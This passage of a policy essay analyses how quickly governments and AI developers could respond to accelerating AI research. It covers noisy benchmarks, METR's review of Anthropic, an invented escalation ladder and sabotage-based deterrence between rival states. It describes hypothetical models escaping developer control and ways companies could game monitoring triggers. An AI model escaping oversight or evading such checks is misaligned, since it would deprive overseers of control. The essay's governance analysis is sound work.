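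The amount of progress AI developers make during a delay is the delay's length multiplied by their pace. The White House task force has 120 days, about four months, for its study. At twice its earlier pace, Anthropic would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in eight months.

| Delay | Length | Progress at 1.3 times the old pace | At 2 times | At 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 0.7 months | 1 month | 1.5 months |
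| METR's investigation at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 3.3 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| The task force's study | 120 days | 5 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| From the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's planned investigations | 5 months | 6.5 months | 10 months | 15 months |

These are months of progress on tests at one company. If the figure for all developers better represents the whole field, the field would make between five and six months of progress during the task force's study.

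### The argument in five premises

A government or a company that had settled its response in advance could skip much of this delay. Set out in full, the argument for doing so has five premises:

1. A measurable sign of the danger appears before the point after which acting no longer helps.
2. Deciding takes up most of the delay, more than detecting the danger or carrying out the response.
3. Someone can specify a suitable response beforehand.
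4. Whoever makes the commitment will keep it when that becomes expensive.
5. False alarms and the reactions of rivals will cost less than the time saved is worth.

An advance commitment can keep up with fast AI progress only if all five conditions hold. For example, a well-designed pause achieves nothing if the alarm comes after a model has escaped, or if it comes early but the company rewrote its promise the week before.

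### A sign that comes in time

The past year gives some support to the idea that a measurable warning sign will come before the dangerous point, if that point is when models can do AI research by themselves. Anthropic's index began to climb faster while its models still depended on people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

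Any estimate of the time left to respond is a guess. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If Todd is right, and if acting no longer helps after full automation, the response window is about a year, and a 120-day study would use up about a third of it.

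Progress is harder to measure when models get nearly everything right. Understanding AI cites MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, on which the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Differences that small could be due to chance. METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", has a similar problem. It measures how long a task would take a human expert if a model can complete it about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

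In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the results still did not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR relied partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic to conclude that the model was roughly on trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

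Noisy tests delay an alarm. Suppose a developer's index normally rises by one point a month, and comparing it with the old trend has a standard error of two points. If the pace doubles, the index gains an extra point each month. After four months it is four points ahead of the trend, or two standard errors, which is a common standard for ruling out chance. By then the developer has made as much progress as it would have made in eight months at the old pace. If the error doubles because scores are nearly perfect, the wait doubles too. A tripling of the pace would show after two months.

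Outsiders wait even longer because they lack the best data. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR saw but could not describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Those models matter because employees may use one for months before the public hears of it. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change in pace. Including the newest internal models rules out that reading, and it raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A watch centre that tracked only product launches could reasonably have reported that nothing unusual was happening.

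The same tests can also raise a false alarm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but the acceleration appeared to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An alarm based on those measures would have been set off by this new way of building models, whether or not AI was speeding up its own development.

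Test scores may also rise while other abilities lag. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on problems with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, but training them this way to choose a research direction is much harder. If such choices come to limit progress, a doubling on checkable tasks will overstate how close full automation is.

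Employees' impressions are a poor substitute for tests. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated the company's overall acceleration at about twofold. METR (2026) had already found in May that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

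Governments could fix some of this. A law could require a developer to give evaluators access to each model on the day most of the developer's employees can use it, which is the date METR used to place unreleased models on its timeline. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give legislators the redacted evidence without revealing it to competitors. Better access would help much less if a dangerous ability arrived suddenly in a single training run. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that new abilities sometimes surprise even a model's developers and that future progress may come in jumps. The evidence so far gives reason to hope for an early sign when progress speeds up over many months, but there is little reason to count on one before a sudden jump.

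### Where the time goes

Governments spend a lot of time deciding. UN forces in Korea lost eleven days after a correct warning in 1950, and American officials have set aside four months to study a technology that is changing in the meantime.

But in Anthropic's case, detection took longer than anything else. METR's main analysis dates the faster trend from October 2025, and its assessment came out in November 2026. In that year the company made about two years' progress at the old pace. No decision rule would have shortened the wait for more data points. Carrying out a response can also be slow. If a company promises to protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service before its engineers know how, they still have to work that out, though they can start sooner.

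However, some apparent measurement work is a late argument over what the company promised. Anthropic rewrote its definition of a doubling in April and again in July. If it had agreed with an evaluator beforehand on the index, the baseline and the dates for checking, the two could have checked a number against a rule. That would have saved weeks, perhaps months, but not narrowed the range of 1.1 to 2.9. Deciding is probably the slow part for a government that begins its study after the alarm, whereas the slow part for a developer that already has the data is working out what they mean.

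### Writing the response beforehand

A few responses suit almost any AI emergency, so officials can write instructions for them now. Whether the danger is theft, sabotage by a model or runaway research, it helps to preserve records, tell the government, restrict access to model weights and let evaluators in.

More specific instructions may not fit what happens. When Covid-19 arrived, Britain's detailed plan was for influenza. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A company that had prepared only for full automation would have had no instructions for the situation METR found in October.

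Developers can avoid this problem by committing to a procedure. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes formal checkpoints, at which a project may enter the next stage only after its staff have made a positive case that it is safe. Nobody has to foresee the particular danger, because work stops unless someone can justify continuing. But the safeguard then depends on who judges the case. A developer that judges its own can approve an argument that outsiders find weak. METR, for example, found the argument about automated research in the February risk report weak.

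*AI 2040*, a detailed plan by the forecasting group AI Futures for how the United States and China should handle AI, recommends another check, called scenario scrutiny. A policy's supporter writes a detailed, plausible story in which the policy succeeds. The group thinks most AI proposals fail this test. Supporters of a pause would have to say who notices the sign that triggers it, what the company's lawyers argue the next morning, and when the pause ends.

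### Keeping an expensive promise

Some advance commitments have held under pressure. The United States imposed the Glenn Amendment's sanctions within two days of India's first test in 1998, and UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 over the objections of Russia and China. In both cases a law or resolution had already made sanctions the default, so anyone who wanted to prevent them had to win a vote.

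AI developers have a weaker record, since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not. The temptation to break such a promise also grows as the models improve. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026, which amounts to a rise of about two thirds in three months. A company that paused could keep selling its existing models, but it would risk much of this growth if customers wanted better ones. Part of the faster growth comes from Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year, making up a larger share of the total.

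A law would take the choice away from the company, but the legislature could still change the law. Congress made its first exception to the Glenn Amendment in under two months. Governments would have their own reasons to relax such a law, such as tax revenue or fear of falling behind China.

A promise to pause briefly is more credible than a promise to pause for a long time. If AI progress has doubled in speed, a two-week pause forgoes about four weeks of progress at the old pace, which would rarely lose a developer its lead. A three-month pause forgoes half a year, which could, because American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. So a company or a legislature is likely to keep a promise to stop briefly while someone checks the evidence. There is no comparable record of open-ended promises to stop until the danger has passed being kept.

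### Errors and competitors

Noise in the data could trigger a rule that stopped all training when the pace appeared to double. The lowest of METR's alternative estimates, 1.1, would mean almost no acceleration. The more harm a false alarm would do, the stronger the evidence needs to be, so an estimate this uncertain can justify a phone call or an inspection far more easily than a national halt.

Developers would also adapt to the rule. If the trigger is a score on a particular index, a company can train less on those tests, report a cautious estimate or argue for a different baseline. If the trigger is the release of a model, the company can keep the model for internal use, where outsiders know least about it. The response would then fall mainly on companies that report honestly.

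Applying the rule to every developer in a country removes part of this problem, because none of them loses ground to a domestic competitor. Treating missing data as a sign of danger also helps, because it gives developers less reason to hide evidence. The rule does not cover foreign developers, and this greatly affects what a government can sensibly promise. Responses to its own companies and to a rival state therefore need separate treatment.

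### A ladder for developers at home

A government can inspect a company on its own territory, question its staff and compel it to hand over records. It can also undo most mistakes. A developer that stops a training run can restart it from a saved copy of the model, losing mainly time and the cost of idle chips.

Hastings-Woodhouse designed her safeguards for a single AI project run by the US government, but several would suit private developers. Staff would report on a regular schedule, whenever the computing effort behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for a pause, so leaders would hear of a problem before they had to pause. Both technical staff and leaders could start an emergency pause.

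The ladder below is an invented example that combines these ideas with the numbers above. It starts with a weak sign that research is accelerating.

| Sign | Response | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's index is one standard error ahead of its old trend | The developer alerts a government watch centre within 24 hours and preserves its training records | Automatic | At the next check, if the index is back on trend |
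| A separate measure agrees, or the developer withholds data needed to check | Evaluators test the newest internal model, and the developer restricts access to its weights | Automatic | After 30 days without further evidence |
| Evaluators think the pace has probably doubled | The developer stops using its newest model to build the next one | Delegated to the head of an evaluation office | After 14 days |
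| A model can do most research unaided, and its developer cannot show that it is under control | All developers in the country stop large training runs | A minister, with a court hearing within days | After 60 days, unless the legislature extends it |
| A model is running outside its developer's control, or a developer defies an order | Officials disconnect whole data centres | The head of government | When a court or the legislature decides |

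If the pace doubles in the example, the index will on average be one standard error ahead after two months. Chance alone will put it that far ahead in about one check in six. That false alarm rate is much too high for a decision to stop training, but acceptable for sending a message to a watch centre. The separate measure should use different data, such as how well unreleased models predict new text, because two scores from the same set of tests may share an error.

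If a company withholds data, the evaluators come in automatically, so the company cannot delay an inspection by redacting its evidence. It can still ask the evaluators to keep what they see confidential.

Suppose the first alarm comes on 1 March and the developer reports it the next day. Evaluators already have a contract and security clearance, so they start work on 5 March. On 22 March they judge that the pace of progress has probably doubled, and the head of the evaluation office orders the two-week halt that afternoon. At the doubled pace, the three weeks since the alarm have brought as much progress as six weeks did before. Ministers then have until 5 April to decide whether to order something stronger, and the newest model does no research on its successor while they decide. If the government had instead started a 120-day study on 1 March, the answer would have come at the end of June,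 after eight months' worth of progress at the old pace.

Most of the time saved comes from having the evaluators ready. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic. If the evaluators in the example took as long, the halt would come on about 21 May, and the developer would have made more than five months of progress since the alarm. Seventeen days may be unrealistic for such a difficult judgement, even with good access. If so, the government could let the head of the evaluation office order a halt on weaker evidence, though this would cause more false alarms.

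The message itself need not take a day. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel modelled on CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

An escaped model may spread in less time than a head of government needs to hold a meeting. It would make sense to delegate a smaller step, such as disconnecting the rented machines running the model, and to leave the decision to disconnect whole data centres to the leader, because hospitals and banks may depend on them. The order still needs a law authorising it and engineers who can carry it out.

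The ladder's main weakness is the halt on all large training runs, because that step is the most expensive and helps foreign competitors most. A minister could refuse to order it, but would have to refuse explicitly, because by then the evaluators would have reported in writing and the developer would have stopped using its newest model for research.

### A rival state's project

A government that fears a foreign AI project has much less information. It cannot interview the researchers or see the test results of unreleased models. Its intelligence agencies might know how much electricity a data centre uses and how many chips it has bought, but they could not tell from this whether a model has begun to improve its successors. In 1998, American intelligence missed even the physical preparations India made for a nuclear test.

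The possible responses are also more dangerous. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argued that states would threaten sabotage to deter one another from racing to superintelligence. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, and a state that keeps control could dominate the rest. Rivals therefore have a reason to disrupt the project either way, by measures ranging from covertly degrading a training run to physically damaging data centres. A government that expects sabotage should decide that a bid for dominance is not worth it. The three men thought the great powers were already approaching this situation, which they compared to mutual nuclear deterrence.

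*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats mutual deterrence, which slows both sides down, as a serious alternative to a race. The case for it is strongest when there is substantial evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close, and there is no better way to limit the risk. But the paper considers it implausible that sabotage could stop AI permanently. An attack on a data centre destroys chips and leaves the rival with its researchers and what they have learned.

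The paper also warns of military escalation. If developers learn to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes will remain, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable. Better security against thieves, which nearly every AI safety plan recommends, would then make this form of deterrence more violent.

It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion, but AI research speeds up gradually. Even with Anthropic's own data, Anthropic and METR could not settle whether July's models had crossed the company's threshold, so a foreign intelligence agency would be guessing. If the state threatening to attack announced a precise limit, for example on the size of a training run, its rival could stay just below it and make its algorithms more efficient. If the state kept the limit vague, the rival might cross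 it without knowing, or decide that it did not exist.

AI Futures tries to fix some of these faults with an agreement between the United States and China. In its scenario, the two countries make the deal in 2029, delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that inspectors monitor data centres to check that nobody is secretly training a more capable model, and that governments limit how quickly new computing power comes into use. The deal depends on what the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction, which means either country can destroy the other's AI chips, but only by accepting the loss of its own.

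Monitoring would give each side far better evidence than spying does. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. This should ease fears of a large secret project, as long as the estimate holds. It would be less reassuring if better algorithms let a few chips do what now takes a huge data centre. Under the deal, those algorithms would be public.

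The threat to destroy chips could still fail without a rule for when to use it. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan covers the visibility of computing power and the stalemate in detail but includes no decision procedures. Suppose inspectors find a laboratory training a model that Chinese officials consider safe and American officials do not. Each government can see the model and can threaten the other's data centres, but they have no agreed way to settle the disagreement.

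Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* also objects that if the deal broke down after several years, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than one that began today, because chips and knowledge would have built up in the meantime. This matters little to someone who thinks extinction is 99% likely without a deal, since a faster race later could hardly add to the risk. But for someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a shortage of computing power to slow progress, the deal could create the explosion it was meant to prevent. The deal's supporters answer that the chips would be destroyed, so the plan relies on the threat to destroy them working when relations between the two countries have collapsed.

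By Schelling's argument, a threat of sabotage deters best if it is automatic. But an automatic attack would rest on the weakest evidence in the whole argument, and a false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers. Preparing for such an attack could also alarm the rival into making its own preparations, as bomber alerts did in the Cold War. A secret commitment, like the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, would carry the same risks without deterring anyone.

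A government can prepare for a rival's project without making that promise. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a permanent group that tracks foreign AI progress and keeps detailed plans for particular situations, such as the theft of a model or a threat of military action. Some first steps could be automatic, such as a message to the other government within hours of an incident and an invitation to inspect. Officials could delegate the defence of their own networks. Leaders would still decide whether to use sabotage or force, with plans for both prepared in advance.

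Waiting for leaders to decide slows the response somewhat. If they take a month and the rival is moving at twice the old pace, the rival makes two months' worth of progress at the old pace and has time to copy its models to other sites, which an attack might then miss. But leaders could use that month to find out whether the laboratory they were about to attack had crossed any line.
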